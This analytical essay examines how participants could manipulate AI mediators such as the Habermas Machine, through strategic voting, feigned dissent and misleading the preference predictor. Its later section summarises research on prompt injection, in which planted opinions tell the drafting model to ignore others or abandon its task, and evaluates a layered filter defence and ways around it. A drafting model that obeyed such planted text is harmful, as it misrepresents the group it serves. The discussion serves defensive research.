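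Even when taking a separate median on each dimension is strategyproof, it can miss compromises that everyone would prefer. Suppose three participants each want one different addition to a statement and nothing else. On a scale from 0 (leave it out) to 1 (include it in full), their ideals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median on every dimension is 0, so all three additions are left out. If people judge a statement by its straight-line distance from their ideal, this result is 1 away from each ideal, while including every addition at one-third strength is only about 0.82 away, so all three would prefer that. Compromises like this are much of what people hope a mediator will find.

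Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that every strategyproof rule is dictatorial if people may have any continuous, convex preferences (roughly, those that favour mixtures over extremes) and the possible outcomes vary in at least two dimensions.

### Statements made of linked claims

One can also treat a statement as a set of claims and let the group accept or reject each one. If the claims are logically independent, and participants care about each separately, a majority vote on each claim is strategyproof. But most statements give reasons for their conclusions, so their claims are not independent.

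Suppose three participants agree that the voting age should fall if and only if 16-year-olds understand politics well enough and voting early creates a lasting habit. The first participant accepts both claims, the second accepts only the claim about understanding, and the third accepts only the claim about habit. Each claim then has the support of two participants, but two of the three oppose lowering the voting age. Combining the three majority views would produce a statement that contradicts itself.

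One solution is to vote on the reasons and derive the conclusion from them. The group then supports lowering the voting age. But the participant who accepts only the claim about understanding can prevent this by pretending to reject that claim too. The claim then loses its majority, and the group no longer supports lowering the voting age. The alternative is to vote on the conclusion alone. Participants who care only about the conclusion then have no reason to lie, but the group is left without agreed reasons.

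In *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (2007), Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved an impossibility theorem similar to Gibbard and Satterthwaite's for sets of claims with sufficiently tight logical connections. They also found that voting on the reasons is strategyproof for people who want the group to give the right reasons, but not for people who care only about the conclusion. A drafting system could have both kinds of participant in the same group, and the organisers wouldn't know which were which.

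### How hard is manipulation?

The theorems show that opportunities to manipulate exist. If those opportunities were rare or nearly impossible to spot, organisers might reasonably ignore them.

Some computer scientists have looked for voting rules that protect against manipulation by making a successful misreport hard to calculate. Parkes and Xia compared the Schulze rule with ranked pairs, another voting rule that isn't affected by clones. Finding a successful misreport is NP-hard under ranked pairs, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case. Under the Schulze rule, a single voter can find one quickly if it exists. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) proved the same for groups of any size, and *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (2018) extended the result to elections in which some votes count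 for more than others.

These results matter little when people rank four drafts. There are only 24 possible ballots, so anyone who knew how the others had voted could try all 24 under either rule. Parkes and Xia also acknowledge that NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and that manipulation may still usually be easy. The main obstacle to manipulating the Habermas Machine is that participants don't see each other's ballots.

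Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how much a voter can gain by voting strategically without seeing the other votes. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks to act as a single strategic voter while everyone else voted honestly. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, a range that includes the Habermas Machine's usual five participants and four drafts. Each network received its own values for the candidates and one of six kinds of partial information about the election, such as each candidate's number of first-place votes or the winner of each pairwise contest, and then chose a ranking to submit.

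Holliday and colleagues measured success as the voter's gain in expected value over an honest ballot, divided by the difference in value between that voter's best and worst candidates. On this measure, the misreport in the five-person example scores 0.2 if the fifth participant values the drafts at 1, 0.6 and 0. Holliday and colleagues averaged the score over thousands of simulated elections, so misreports that backfired lowered a network's average. For comparison, they calculated what an ideal manipulator with full information would gain.

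They tested eight voting rules and found large differences in manipulability. The Borda rule, which gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot, was highly manipulable even with limited information. An example from Shah's lecture slides, *CSC304 L15*, shows why. Two voters rank four candidates b, a, c, d, and a third ranks them a, b, c, d. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, b beats a by 8 to 7. If the third voter moves b to the bottom, b falls to 6 and a wins. The voter needs to know little more than who the main rival is. The same change fails under the Schulze rule, because two of the three voters still prefer b to everyone else.

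An ideal manipulator had good opportunities under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, but the networks were poor at exploiting them. The least manipulable rules overall were Minimax, which picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which deletes the weakest win in every cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated. In one set of simulations, where Holliday and colleagues placed voters and candidates at random on a plane and voters preferred closer candidates, even the best networks could not profit from manipulating either rule.

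How much the networks gained depended heavily on the kind of information they had. In the other two sets of simulations, large enough networks learned to manipulate all eight rules profitably when they knew who would win each pairwise contest. When they knew only who would win the election if everyone voted honestly, they achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant runoff, but almost no gain, or a loss, under Minimax and Split Cycle. Participants in the Habermas Machine have even less information when they first rank the drafts. They can read the drafts and guess at the opinions behind them, but they don't know which draft is ahead.

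The experiment has limits as a guide to drafting systems. Only one voter was strategic, and the preferences came from random models rather than from people who had read the same four drafts. It also covered only rankings. Participants who deliberate together on several questions might learn each other's views well enough to predict pairwise contests, and the networks' results show that this knowledge is useful.

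### Did the designers choose the Schulze rule for its robustness?

Holliday and colleagues did not include the Schulze rule among the eight they tested, but it is closely related to the two that best resisted manipulation, Split Cycle and Minimax. They note that a Schulze winner is always also a Split Cycle winner, and Schulze cites simulations in which his rule agreed with Minimax in almost 99% of cases. It would be surprising if the Schulze rule were as easy to manipulate as Borda.

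Being related to Split Cycle doesn't guarantee that a rule resists manipulation. Stable Voting, one of the eight, also always picks from the Split Cycle winners, yet it was barely manipulable with 11 voters and noticeably more so with 10. Holliday and colleagues attribute the difference to how it handles drawn contests, which are possible only with an even number of voters. When they occur, Stable Voting leaves fewer ties for first place than a rule like Minimax does, which gives a single voter more power. Someone would have to run the same experiment on the Schulze rule to find out whether it behaves more like Minimax or Stable Voting. A rule with a good average score can still be manipulated. The misreport in the five-person example produces the same tie between A and B under Minimax and Split Cycle.

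According to the online explainer, the designers of the Habermas Machine chose the Schulze rule partly for its robustness to strategic voting. The *Science* article by Tessler and colleagues gives only independence of clones as the reason. The explainer also draws on the article's supplementary materials, so the robustness reason may come from there. But David Parkes, a co-author of the article, was also an author of the comparison that found the Schulze rule easier to manipulate than ranked pairs and suggested using ranked pairs in practice.

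The claim is defensible if "robust" means that a voter who can't see the other ballots will probably find the rule hard to exploit, but false if "robust" means that honest ranking is always best. Either way, the claim covers only the rankings, not the opinions and critiques.

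## Exaggerated opinions and tactical critiques

Participants give the Habermas Machine mostly prose, and no voting rule governs how the generator uses it. The best evidence on how much each side's prose counts comes from the 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues. They found that 96% of group statements fell within the range of their group's opinions, and they also measured how far the statements leaned towards the minority. In divided groups, 29% of participants were in the minority on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which matches their share, and 0.36 in the revised statements.

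### How the study measured weight

The weights come from the same 768-number lists, called text embeddings, that lie behind the 96% figure. For each question the researchers embedded one short text accepting the proposal and another rejecting it, and scored every other text by projecting it onto the line between the two. If e(x) is the list for text x, and e(yes) and e(no) are the lists for the two reference texts, one way to write the score is

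s(x) = (e(x) − e(no)) · (e(yes) − e(no)) / |e(yes) − e(no)|².

This gives 0 for the rejection and 1 for the acceptance. Reasons, tone and side issues have little effect on the result, because they change the list in other directions.

The researchers sorted participants into a majority and a minority by their answers to an earlier survey, not by what they wrote. They then found the weighted average of the members' scores that best matched the group statement's score, and added up the minority members' weights. They did this separately for each kind of split, such as four against one, and averaged the results.

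By a rough calculation, the change from 0.29 to 0.36 means that after the critiques each minority member had about 1.24 times an equal share of the weight (0.36/0.29) and each majority member about 0.90 times (0.64/0.71). A minority member therefore counted for nearly 1.4 times as much as a majority member.

Neither the 96% nor the weights limit how far a misreport can move a statement. The 96% is based on the range of opinions people submitted. A participant who overstates an opinion widens that range, so a statement could fall inside it and still lie outside the range of the group's actual opinions. The weights describe where statements ended up. If one member had written something else, a statement might have moved by more or less than the weights suggest.

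### Could feigned dissent pay?

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and that the revision then moves towards the critics. The generator cannot check whether critiques are sincere, so if critics do gain extra weight in the revision, participants might gain it by feigning objections.

Feigning or exaggerating opposition helps only people who already want the statement to move towards the dissenters. A mild opponent of votes at 16 could write like a fierce one, and a lukewarm supporter who wants a more cautious text could write as if they opposed the change. A strong supporter has no reason to pose as an opponent, because the statement would move the wrong way. They could complain that the draft doesn't go far enough, but the study does not report whether such complaints gain weight.

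Feigned dissent may not work as well as real dissent. Participants choose the revised winner by ranking the drafts, so the extra weight given to dissent may partly reflect how much the majority was willing to concede. Real dissenters may also give more specific reasons than people who invent theirs. But the majority never sees the critiques, so although it can judge whether a concession is tolerable, it cannot tell whether anyone needed it.

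The study did not test any of this. Nobody asked participants to feign dissent, and the experiment that withheld critiques from the machine withheld all of them at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one person's critique. The evidence is equally consistent with a machine whose statements shift in favor of people who feign dissent and one whose statements change only in response to good objections.

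### When the statement is an average

The initial weights suggest a simple model in which the statement sits at the average of the group's positions. In an example with five participants, the positions are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4 on a scale from −1 (completely against) to +1 (completely in favour). Each participant wants the statement as close as possible to their own position. The table compares the average with the median, which is strategyproof for such preferences.

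| What participants report | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| The fourth reports −1, the rest are honest | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| The three supporters report +1, the rest are honest | 0.48 | 1 |
| Supporters report +1, opponents report −1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Under the average, the fourth participant gains by exaggerating, because the statement moves from 0.44 to 0.28 away from their true position, but under the median they gain nothing. The three supporters also have a reason to exaggerate under the average. Under the median, the same exaggeration would hurt them, because the statement would be at 1 when they wanted 0.6.

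If everyone exaggerates under the average, nobody can do better by changing only their own report. The supporters want a result above 0.2 and the opponents want one below it, but their reports are already at the top and bottom of the scale. The exaggerations nearly cancel out, moving the result only from 0.24 to 0.2, but none of the five reports expresses its author's view. An organiser reading them would see a group split between two extremes, when in fact three members mildly support the change and two mildly oppose it.

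The small change in the result also depends on these particular numbers. Suppose instead that three people barely support the proposal, at 0.1, and two strongly oppose it, at −0.9. The honest average is −0.3. Once everyone acts strategically, the supporters can raise their reports until the statement reaches 0.1, exactly where they want it, and the opponents cannot lower it because they can't report below −1. The result moves from opposition to slight support. When everyone exaggerates, the average loses most of its information about how strongly people feel, and the larger side gains.

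Honest participants do worst in a group of exaggerators. In the original example, if everyone but the fifth participant exaggerates, the average is 0.32 instead of 0.2, further from the fifth participant's position of −0.4. People who would rather be honest may therefore start to exaggerate once they suspect others do.

The Habermas Machine generates drafts and holds votes on them, so its result should behave more like a median than an average. If the drafts differ only in how far they support the proposal, and participants prefer drafts closer to their own positions, then the favourite draft of the person in the middle beats every other draft head to head, and the Schulze rule elects it. In the example, the winner would be the available draft closest to 0.6. An exaggerated opinion could still pull the whole pool of drafts downwards, leaving the closest draft further from 0.6. The measured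 weight of 0.29 suggests that the pool matters a good deal, since a machine that always reached the median would give the minority almost no weight.

### Average and median in the laboratory

People exaggerate when a rule averages their answers. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, gave each of 168 people a position between 0 and 20 and asked them to choose a number in the same range. The result was the average of the chosen numbers, and participants earned more the closer it came to their position. In theory, those below 10 should choose 0 and those above 10 should choose 20. In the version where people knew how positions were distributed, they chose exactly the predicted number 44.4% of the time and their own position 8.9% of the time.

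People whose positions were near the ends of the scale exaggerated more often, choosing an extreme 58% of the time, compared with 23% for those near the centre. They can be fairly sure which way they want to pull the result, while people near the centre have to guess. Telling people how positions were distributed made little difference, but experience and information about earlier results made strategic choices more common. The participants were mostly economics students, over a third of whom had taken a course in game theory, so other people might be slower to learn to answer strategically.

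Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, compared an average with a version of the median. Groups of five divided a fixed budget among three public projects. Since the median amounts need not add up to the budget, the median rule scaled them all by the same factor to fit. Under the average, people proposed extreme allocations when it was easy to see that this was their best move, but fewer found their best move when it was harder to work out.

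The scaling makes the median rule manipulable too. In one of Puppe and Rollmann's examples, five voters divide 100 units, and the first wants to split them 20, 20 and 60. If all five are honest, the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which the rule scales up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If the first voter instead proposes 35, 35 and 30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30. These add up to only 50, so the rule doubles them to the first voter's preferred split of 20, 20 and 60. In the experiment, two of the four sets of preferences gave someone such an opportunity, but no participant exploited it.

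People also misreported their preferences under the median rule. They were honest more often than under the average, but less often than Puppe and Rollmann expected, even when honesty was among their best options. Many couldn't affect the result, so they lost nothing by misreporting. The median rule still produced better results for the group as a whole. A designer could therefore get better outcomes from a median without getting an accurate record of what people think.

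Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how common strategic behaviour is. *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2018) cites a study of US primary elections that found obvious strategic behaviour in only about 13% of voters.

In all of these experiments, people chose numbers or ballots, which a visible formula turned into a result. Participants who write prose have no such formula, and nobody knows how far the word "disaster" moves a statement compared with "mistake". If people exploit a rule mainly when the best move is obvious, participants in a drafting system will probably exaggerate and rarely try anything subtler.

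### Misleading the preference predictor

Overstatement can also change a participant's simulated ballot, but only if it changes the order of the preference predictor's scores for the drafts. The machine keeps only that order, so if a participant's scores for three drafts are 1.2, 0.9 and −0.5, stronger language that doubled all three would leave the ballot the same.

An exaggerated opinion may lead the predictor to rank the drafts in an order that hurts the writer. Suppose there are five participants, and the drafts propose votes at 16 in all elections, votes at 16 in local elections only, and no change. One participant likes the local-elections compromise best and no change second. Of the other four, one ranks the drafts local, all, no change; another ranks them all, local, no change; and two rank them no change, local, all. If the predictor gets the first participant's ranking right, the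 compromise wins, beating no change by 3 to 2 and votes in all elections by 4 to 1. If that participant writes a fierce attack on lowering the voting age, the predictor may put no change at the top of their ballot. No change then beats both other drafts by 3 to 2, and the participant's favourite is eliminated before anyone can read it. Running four simulated elections may not help, because the predictor uses the same paragraph each time.

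Misleading the predictor on purpose takes more skill. In the earlier five-person example, a participant gained by ranking a popular rival draft last. To get the same effect in writing, they would have to criticise what is distinctive about the rival without damaging their own favourite. They would also have to guess what drafts that don't exist yet will say and how the other participants will rank them.

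Tessler and colleagues have published the human feedback they used to train the machine, so a determined participant with technical skills could reduce the guesswork by training an approximate copy of the predictor and testing paragraphs on it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants the machine's predictions so that they can correct mistakes. This would help honest people whose views the model gets wrong, such as those who don't write in standard English, but it would also show a strategic writer which ballot each version of a paragraph produces.

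### Bringing new drafts into the contest

Strategic nomination means adding or withdrawing a candidate to change who wins an election. Nicolaus Tideman, who defined independence of clones, recalls winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. In *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues point out that strategic nomination is even easier when the candidates are drafts of a text, since anyone can add a near-copy of an existing draft. Participants in the Habermas Machine cannot add drafts directly, but they can mention an idea, hoping the generator will write a draft based on it.

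Drafts are clones if no voter ranks any other draft between them. Under a rule that is independent of clones, adding or removing a clone cannot change whether one of the clones wins, or whether any particular other draft wins. So a participant gains nothing by prompting the generator for ten copies of their favourite draft instead of one, and cannot split a rival draft's support by prompting for copies of it. *Obvious Independence of Clones*, an earlier paper by Berker and colleagues (2022), shows that voters have difficulty seeing that the Schulze rule has this property, so some participants may waste effort adding copies.

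Independence of clones does not settle which clone wins. Berker and colleagues prove this for the Schulze rule with an example that fits a drafting system well. Fifteen people rank four drafts. P is a compromise, P′ is the same text with one clause altered, and Q and R are different statements:

- Six people rank them P, P′, Q, R.
- Five people rank them R, P′, P, Q.
- Two people rank them Q, R, P, P′.
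- Two people rank them Q, R, P′, P.

Draft P wins until P′ is added to the pool, and then the two tie, although eight of the fifteen participants prefer P to P′. P beats P′ directly with strength 8, but a chain of wins from P′ through Q and R to P has strength 9, as does a chain from P to P′. If a coin toss breaks the tie, whoever wanted the altered clause has an even chance of getting it against the wishes of the majority.

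The protection also fails for drafts that some voters treat as slightly different, as Chooi and colleagues warned, and it never applied to drafts that differ in substance. In the earlier example of nine people, four rank the drafts A > B > C, three rank them C > A > B, and two rank them B > C > A. Draft A wins, but C would have beaten A by 5 to 4 if B had not been there. The four people who like A best would therefore gain if one of them wrote a paragraph that led the generator to produce B, even though B loses. A and B are not clones, because two people rank C between them.

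To find a B deliberately, a participant would need to know the others' preferences in detail, so this seems an unlikely tactic for a first opinion. It is much simpler to get a favourable draft into the pool and hope it wins. A participant can do this honestly by proposing a good compromise, and generators ought to reward that. It becomes misreporting only if they misstate their views to get the draft written.

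On Habermolt, AI agents write drafts for their users and nominate them directly. The platform places each new draft in the middle of every agent's existing ranking until that agent reconsiders it. Low and colleagues regard this as an unbiased starting position. Before the agents have assessed the draft, however, it can beat any text that most of them rank in the lower half of their lists, though the current winner will usually rank higher than that.

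Low and colleagues expected the conflict between writing to win and writing to represent to make the statements worse. They compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. Habermolt's method produced the statements that best represented the participants. Methods in which one model wrote the drafts and the agents only ranked them did worse. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents were not trying to manipulate the result, so the comparison cannot show how well the platform would work if they were.

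### What participants know at each stage

Almost every tactic described so far works better with more information. Laboratory studies cited in *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* found that strategic voting increased with what people knew about others' preferences and actions. The Habermas Machine reveals information gradually:

| Stage | What the participant has seen | What remains hidden |
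|---|---|---|
| Writing an opinion | The question | Everyone else's opinions |
| Ranking the initial drafts | The drafts that won the simulated elections | The discarded drafts and other people's rankings |
| Writing a critique | Which initial draft won | Other people's critiques |
| Ranking the revised drafts | How the machine responded to the critiques | Who asked for which change |
| Comparing the two winners | The initial and revised winners | What the others will choose |

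Groups discussed three questions in about an hour, so participants also learned from one question to the next. Before writing an opinion on the third question, a participant had already seen which drafts the group chose on the first two and how the machine revised each one after the participant critiqued it. That gave them only two trials, but a standing committee that used the machine every week would soon have many more.

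Seeing the winning draft before writing a critique especially helps people near the centre. A participant at 0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1 may not know, when writing an opinion, whether the group will end up above or below them, and exaggerating in the wrong direction would push the statement further from their view. After reading a winning draft at 0.24, they know to pull it upwards. People near the centre exaggerated least in the experiment by De Sinopoli and colleagues, and seeing the winner removes one of their reasons for holding back.

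Participants writing an opinion can only guess which arguments will matter, but when they write a critique they can also see the winning draft and ask for changes to particular sentences. They can invent an objection to a clause they find harmless and not mention one they care about, hoping that the generator will give up the first and keep the second. The preference predictor also uses the critique, so a complaint about the winning draft may lower the critic's predicted ranking of any similar revision. This could help the critic get rid of the draft, or it could eliminate a revision they would have liked.

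The later votes limit what a tactical critique can achieve. Suppose the participant at −0.2 feigns outrage, and the statement moves from 0.24 to 0.08. The three participants at 0.6 will prefer the initial winner when they compare the two, so the outrage achieves nothing if the organisers let that comparison decide. But people judge statements by more than their position. Participants chose the revised winner about two-thirds of the time, and a majority might accept a small shift against it in return for a clearer text. The most effective tactical critique would therefore probably be a moderate one, in which the participant asks for improvements everyone wants and includes one change that the majority doesn't.

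### The missing experiment

There are no known experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which real or simulated participants misreport their views to a drafting system. The closest work on a system of this kind, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (2025), studies a different form of attack, in which instructions are planted in participants' text. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, an article about Habermolt, leaves the strategic properties of the platform's voting rule to future research.

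*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for testing how language models vote. A model receives its own preferences, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule, then submits a ballot. A program tries every possible ballot to check whether the model could gain by misreporting its preferences and, if so, which misreport is best. The full design would collect 9,600 responses from four models across 600 elections, under several prompts, including ones that encourage sincere or strategic voting. So far the benchmark has only baseline figures from the program and no results from models. It also leaves out the Schulze rule and covers only ballots.

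The same approach could be adapted to prose. Researchers could take the opinions and critiques from a real group, replace one participant's text with an exaggerated version, and run the machine many times with each version, because the generator can produce different statements from identical text. That participant could then rank the resulting statements without knowing which version had produced them. A program can try all 24 rankings of four drafts, but there are too many possible paragraphs to test them all. The experiment could therefore prove that a particular exaggeration helps the participant, but failing to find one would not prove that the system is safe.

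## Text addressed to the drafting model

A participant who submits a false opinion relies on the model to treat it as sincere and write drafts that reflect a view nobody holds. A participant can also try to change the model's task by writing text that tells it to favour one side or disregard the rest of the group. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the participants' opinions as a single stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

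A participant can plant an instruction to the drafting model in their written opinion, such as telling it to ignore everyone else's opinions. A human mediator would not obey such an instruction, but a model might, whereas an invented objection could fool either just as easily. A planted instruction need not misreport anything, since the participant may sincerely hold the view they want the model to write. It is also usually easier to spot than a false opinion. The problem arises only where participants write prose, because ranked ballots leave no room for instructions.

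People already write text intended to influence the AI systems used to evaluate them. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) presents real résumés containing text meant to make a screening model overrate the applicant. Some academics have hidden messages in their papers to influence AI-written reviews. Nobody seems to have reported a case involving a drafting system, but so far little has depended on what these systems write.

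### Planting one text in each group

The main evidence comes from *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, a study by Jairo Gudiño, Clément Contet, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo, last revised in February 2026. They gave three small models (LLaMA 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B) opinions that people had written for the Habermas Machine experiments. They kept the 301 questions that began with "Should" and had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. They used 62 for testing and the other 239 to train a defence.

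A classifier labelled each opinion as agreeing with the proposal (+1), disagreeing (−1) or ambiguous (0), and the average of the labels gave the group's net position. A group with one supporter, three opponents and one undecided member has a net position of −0.4. The researchers made up to 80 copies of each set of opinions and replaced one opinion in each copy with a planted text. Some planted texts favoured the proposal and others opposed it. In some, the researchers told the model to abandon its task, and in others they falsely said the task was complete and set a new one. The planted texts used five rhetorical styles: direct orders, claims that agreement was impossible, emotional appeals, false expert endorsements and invented statistics.

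The outcome measured was whether the statement kept its direction (agree, disagree or ambiguous) when the planted text was present. This measure misses attacks that remove the minority's concerns without changing the direction. It also counts changes the attacker would not have wanted.

### Which statements changed

Statements were least stable when the group was evenly split. In groups that leaned one way, texts supporting the opposite view destabilized statements the most.

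*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the first author of the February study, extended the experiment to seven small models. In all seven, statements that had been ambiguous changed more often than the rest. Texts supporting the proposal moved 79.2% of ambiguous statements to agreement, and texts opposing it moved 49.2% to disagreement. The content of the planted text clearly mattered, because supportive texts can have moved at most the remaining 20.8% to disagreement, well below the 49.2% for opposing texts.

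Topic also mattered in the February study, where statements on education, green policies and environmental regulation changed more often than those on institutions, infrastructure, public spending and tax. Among the rhetorical styles, direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked best, although the results varied widely. Gudiño and colleagues describe these two styles as rational-sounding, but an order contains little argument. The thesis offers the better explanation that the models are less susceptible to persuasion than to errors about who is entitled to instruct them.

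The researchers also asked which political parties would gain from the attacks. They had a language model read the 2024 manifestos of 15 UK parties and record each party's position on the test questions. Attacks that favoured the positions of the Conservatives and Reform UK tended to succeed more often than those that favoured green parties, Scottish and Welsh nationalists, Sinn Féin and People Before Profit. The thesis found a similar gap in nearly all seven models. No party was involved in the attacks, and the cause of the gap is unclear. Parties take positions on different questions, so the gap may reflect which topics are easy to attack rather than a political leaning in the models.

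### A defence in three layers

Gudiño and colleagues tested a defence on LLaMA 3.1 8B. It begins with a filter, a separate language model called GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which checks each opinion individually against written rules. If an opinion breaks them, the filter replaces the whole text with a note that it has been deleted. The filter flagged 99.31% of the planted texts and none of the 753 genuine opinions sampled. However, the 10,926 planted texts came from only 40 templates, filled in with different proposals.

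The system then converts each remaining opinion into a label for its direction and a short list of reasons written by another model. This removes most of the participant's wording, including any commands the filter missed. It can also lose nuance, and the summarising model may add reasons the participant didn't give.

Finally, the researchers trained the generator to list each participant's position, work out the net position and only then write a statement that matches it. Training rewarded the model for using the right format, for matching the group's direction and for staying close in meaning to the statement it would have written without an attack. The reward for meaning was

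2 × [cos(v, v_clean) − cos(v, v_average)],

where v, v_clean and v_average are text embeddings of the new statement, the attack-free statement and the average of 3,000 other statements, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are. Subtracting the second term stops the model from earning the reward with a bland statement that would suit any group.

The thesis reports how often statements changed direction as Gudiño-Rosero added each layer:

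| Defence | Statements that changed direction |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Filter | 47.7% |
| Filter and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Filter, structured opinions and training | 20.2% |

In the second row, the filter removed over 99% of the planted texts, yet nearly half of the statements still changed direction. Planted instructions can't have caused most of those changes, because almost none of the instructions reached the generator.

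Part of the explanation may be how the researchers chose their cases. Even without an attack, 63% of LLaMA's statements did not match the group's net position. The same was true of 56% of the Habermas Machine's own statements, though a good compromise for a group split three to two might count as ambiguous. To isolate the effect of attacks, the researchers kept only the cases where the original statement did match. But if a model matches only 37% of the time, some of those matches are probably luck, and almost any change to the input could undo them, especially one as substantial as deleting an opinion. A useful control would have replaced one opinion with an ordinary paragraph expressing the same view, but neither version of the study describes one. The 57.9% therefore probably overstates how often the model obeyed a planted text. The comparison is also inexact, because the thesis leaves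 out the attacker when calculating the majority for the defended systems.

Most of the improvement came from training the model to count how many people are on each side. That is a drawback in a system meant to find common ground, because a group split three to two must now get a statement that sides with the three. The Habermas Machine's revised statements, by contrast, gave minorities more than proportional weight.

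### What the defence left open

In groups that clearly leaned one way, most of the remaining failures were statements that became ambiguous rather than switching sides. Evenly split groups fared worse. In the February study, the defended model still pushed the statements for a notable share of these groups into clear agreement or disagreement.

Some of this may be simple arithmetic. If two people support a proposal and two oppose it, deleting one opponent's text leaves a majority in favour. This would explain an odd result in the thesis, where 21.1% of ambiguous statements moved to agreement when the planted text had argued against the proposal. The training instructions may also have contributed. The February version defines a tie as ambiguous, but its template for the model's answer allows only "agree" or "disagree" as the final result, and neither worked example is a tie.

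The defence also changed statements when there was no attack. In the thesis, the defended and undefended models differed on direction in about 15% of such cases. In the February study, the rate was below 20% for most net positions but peaked at roughly 55–80% near −0.5. Gudiño and colleagues call these the most contested groups, but a group with three opponents and one supporter, a clear majority against, also has a net position of −0.5.

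The filter lets false opinions through by design. Its rules forbid instructions to the model but allow emotional language and non-factual reasoning, as long as the text does not try to override the model's task. That seems right, since a filter that deleted opinions that seemed insincere would threaten the process more than most liars do. But it means the filter does not stop participants from feigning outrage.

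The rules that forbid participants to mention AI or say how it should behave would be hard to apply elsewhere. One of the original questions was whether to restrict algorithms in hiring, which is difficult to discuss without mentioning AI. A group debating how an AI system should behave could hardly say anything. The filter flagged no genuine opinions in the test, so it may have applied the rules loosely. The rules would be even harder to apply to critiques, because their purpose is to request changes to the draft. The researchers tested the filter only on opinions, so the lack of false alarms is weak evidence about how it would handle critiques.

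The thesis points out that anyone can study a published filter and write text to get past it, so a high detection rate on known attacks doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch new ones. Both versions tested only attacks that a person could read, and not strings of characters that look like gibberish to humans but are designed to affect a model.

### What the missing stages might catch

The study tested only the generator, without the simulated election, the participants' own rankings or the critique round, any of which might have stopped a distorted statement.

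The models were also small and general-purpose, whereas the Habermas Machine's generator was larger and specially trained. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that one could build a similar machine from ordinary chatbots, and the study's results are more relevant to such a system. A generator trained for one task, or a larger current model, might be less likely to follow participants' instructions, but the study tested neither.

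The simulated election would help if the planted text succeeded in only some drafts. If it had an independent 79% chance of succeeding in each of sixteen drafts, it would succeed in all of them only about 2% of the time, so there would nearly always be a sound draft to choose. But the chances are not really independent, because every draft starts from the same opinions, and a text that succeeds in one draft may well succeed in them all. The preference predictor offers firmer protection because it reads one participant's text at a time. A planted instruction can therefore distort the attacker's simulated ballot but not the other four.

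The other four members' ballots are least useful when those members are evenly divided, which is also where the generator is weakest. Suppose two members support a proposal, two oppose it and the fifth plants text in its favour. If the predictor treats that text as support, a draft that simply endorses the proposal would get three of the five ballots and could win.

Participants would probably reject a draft that was off-topic or absurdly one-sided, provided they had a better one to choose. A subtler distortion would be harder to notice, because they have not read one another's opinions. If a statement leans further in one direction than they expected, they may conclude that the rest of the group does too. They could object in the critique round and get the text corrected, but the attacker could also use that round to plant another instruction, this time after reading the winning draft.

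Newer systems may lack some of these checks. On Habermolt, AI agents can read everyone's opinions before ranking the drafts, so a planted text could reach the models that cast other participants' votes. This cannot happen in the Habermas Machine. Users can correct what their agents submit, but Low and colleagues found that only eight of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through a platform-hosted agent had ever revised one.

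## Coordinated groups and false participants

A participant can exaggerate or plant an instruction alone. Participants can also plan their messages together, and one person can take part under several names. A procedure that is safe against any participant acting alone may still fail against one of these tactics.

### Group strategyproofness

A procedure is group strategyproof if no set of participants can ever misreport together in a way that leaves all of them better off. Berga and Moreno (2020), in *Preference Reversal and Group Strategy-Proofness*, define this for a rule f that picks one option from everyone's rankings. Write P_C for the true rankings of a coalition C and P_−C for everyone else's. The coalition can manipulate f if it has false rankings P′_C such that every member prefers

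f(P′_C, P_−C) to f(P_C, P_−C).

A coalition can have just one member, so every group strategyproof rule is also strategyproof. The reverse doesn't hold, because ordinary strategyproofness only rules out gains from changing one report while the others stay fixed.

Suppose five participants vote separately on whether to add each of three clauses to a statement, and 110 means wanting the first two clauses but not the third. Three participants want 110, 101 and 011, and the other two want 000. Everyone prefers results that differ from their ideal on fewer clauses. If all five vote honestly, each clause gets two votes and fails, and nobody can do better by changing only their own votes. But if the first three all vote for every clause, all three pass. Each of the three now disagrees with the result on one clause instead of two, while the other two get the result they like least.

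Aradhye and Peters (2024), in *Group strategy-proof rules in multidimensional binary domains*, prove that with these preferences clause-by-clause majority voting resists such coalitions when there are only three participants or only two clauses, but not in larger cases. They also study a stricter requirement, that no coalition can make some of its members better off without making other members worse off. With at least four participants and three clauses, no rule can meet this requirement while treating participants alike, treating clauses alike and respecting unanimous votes.

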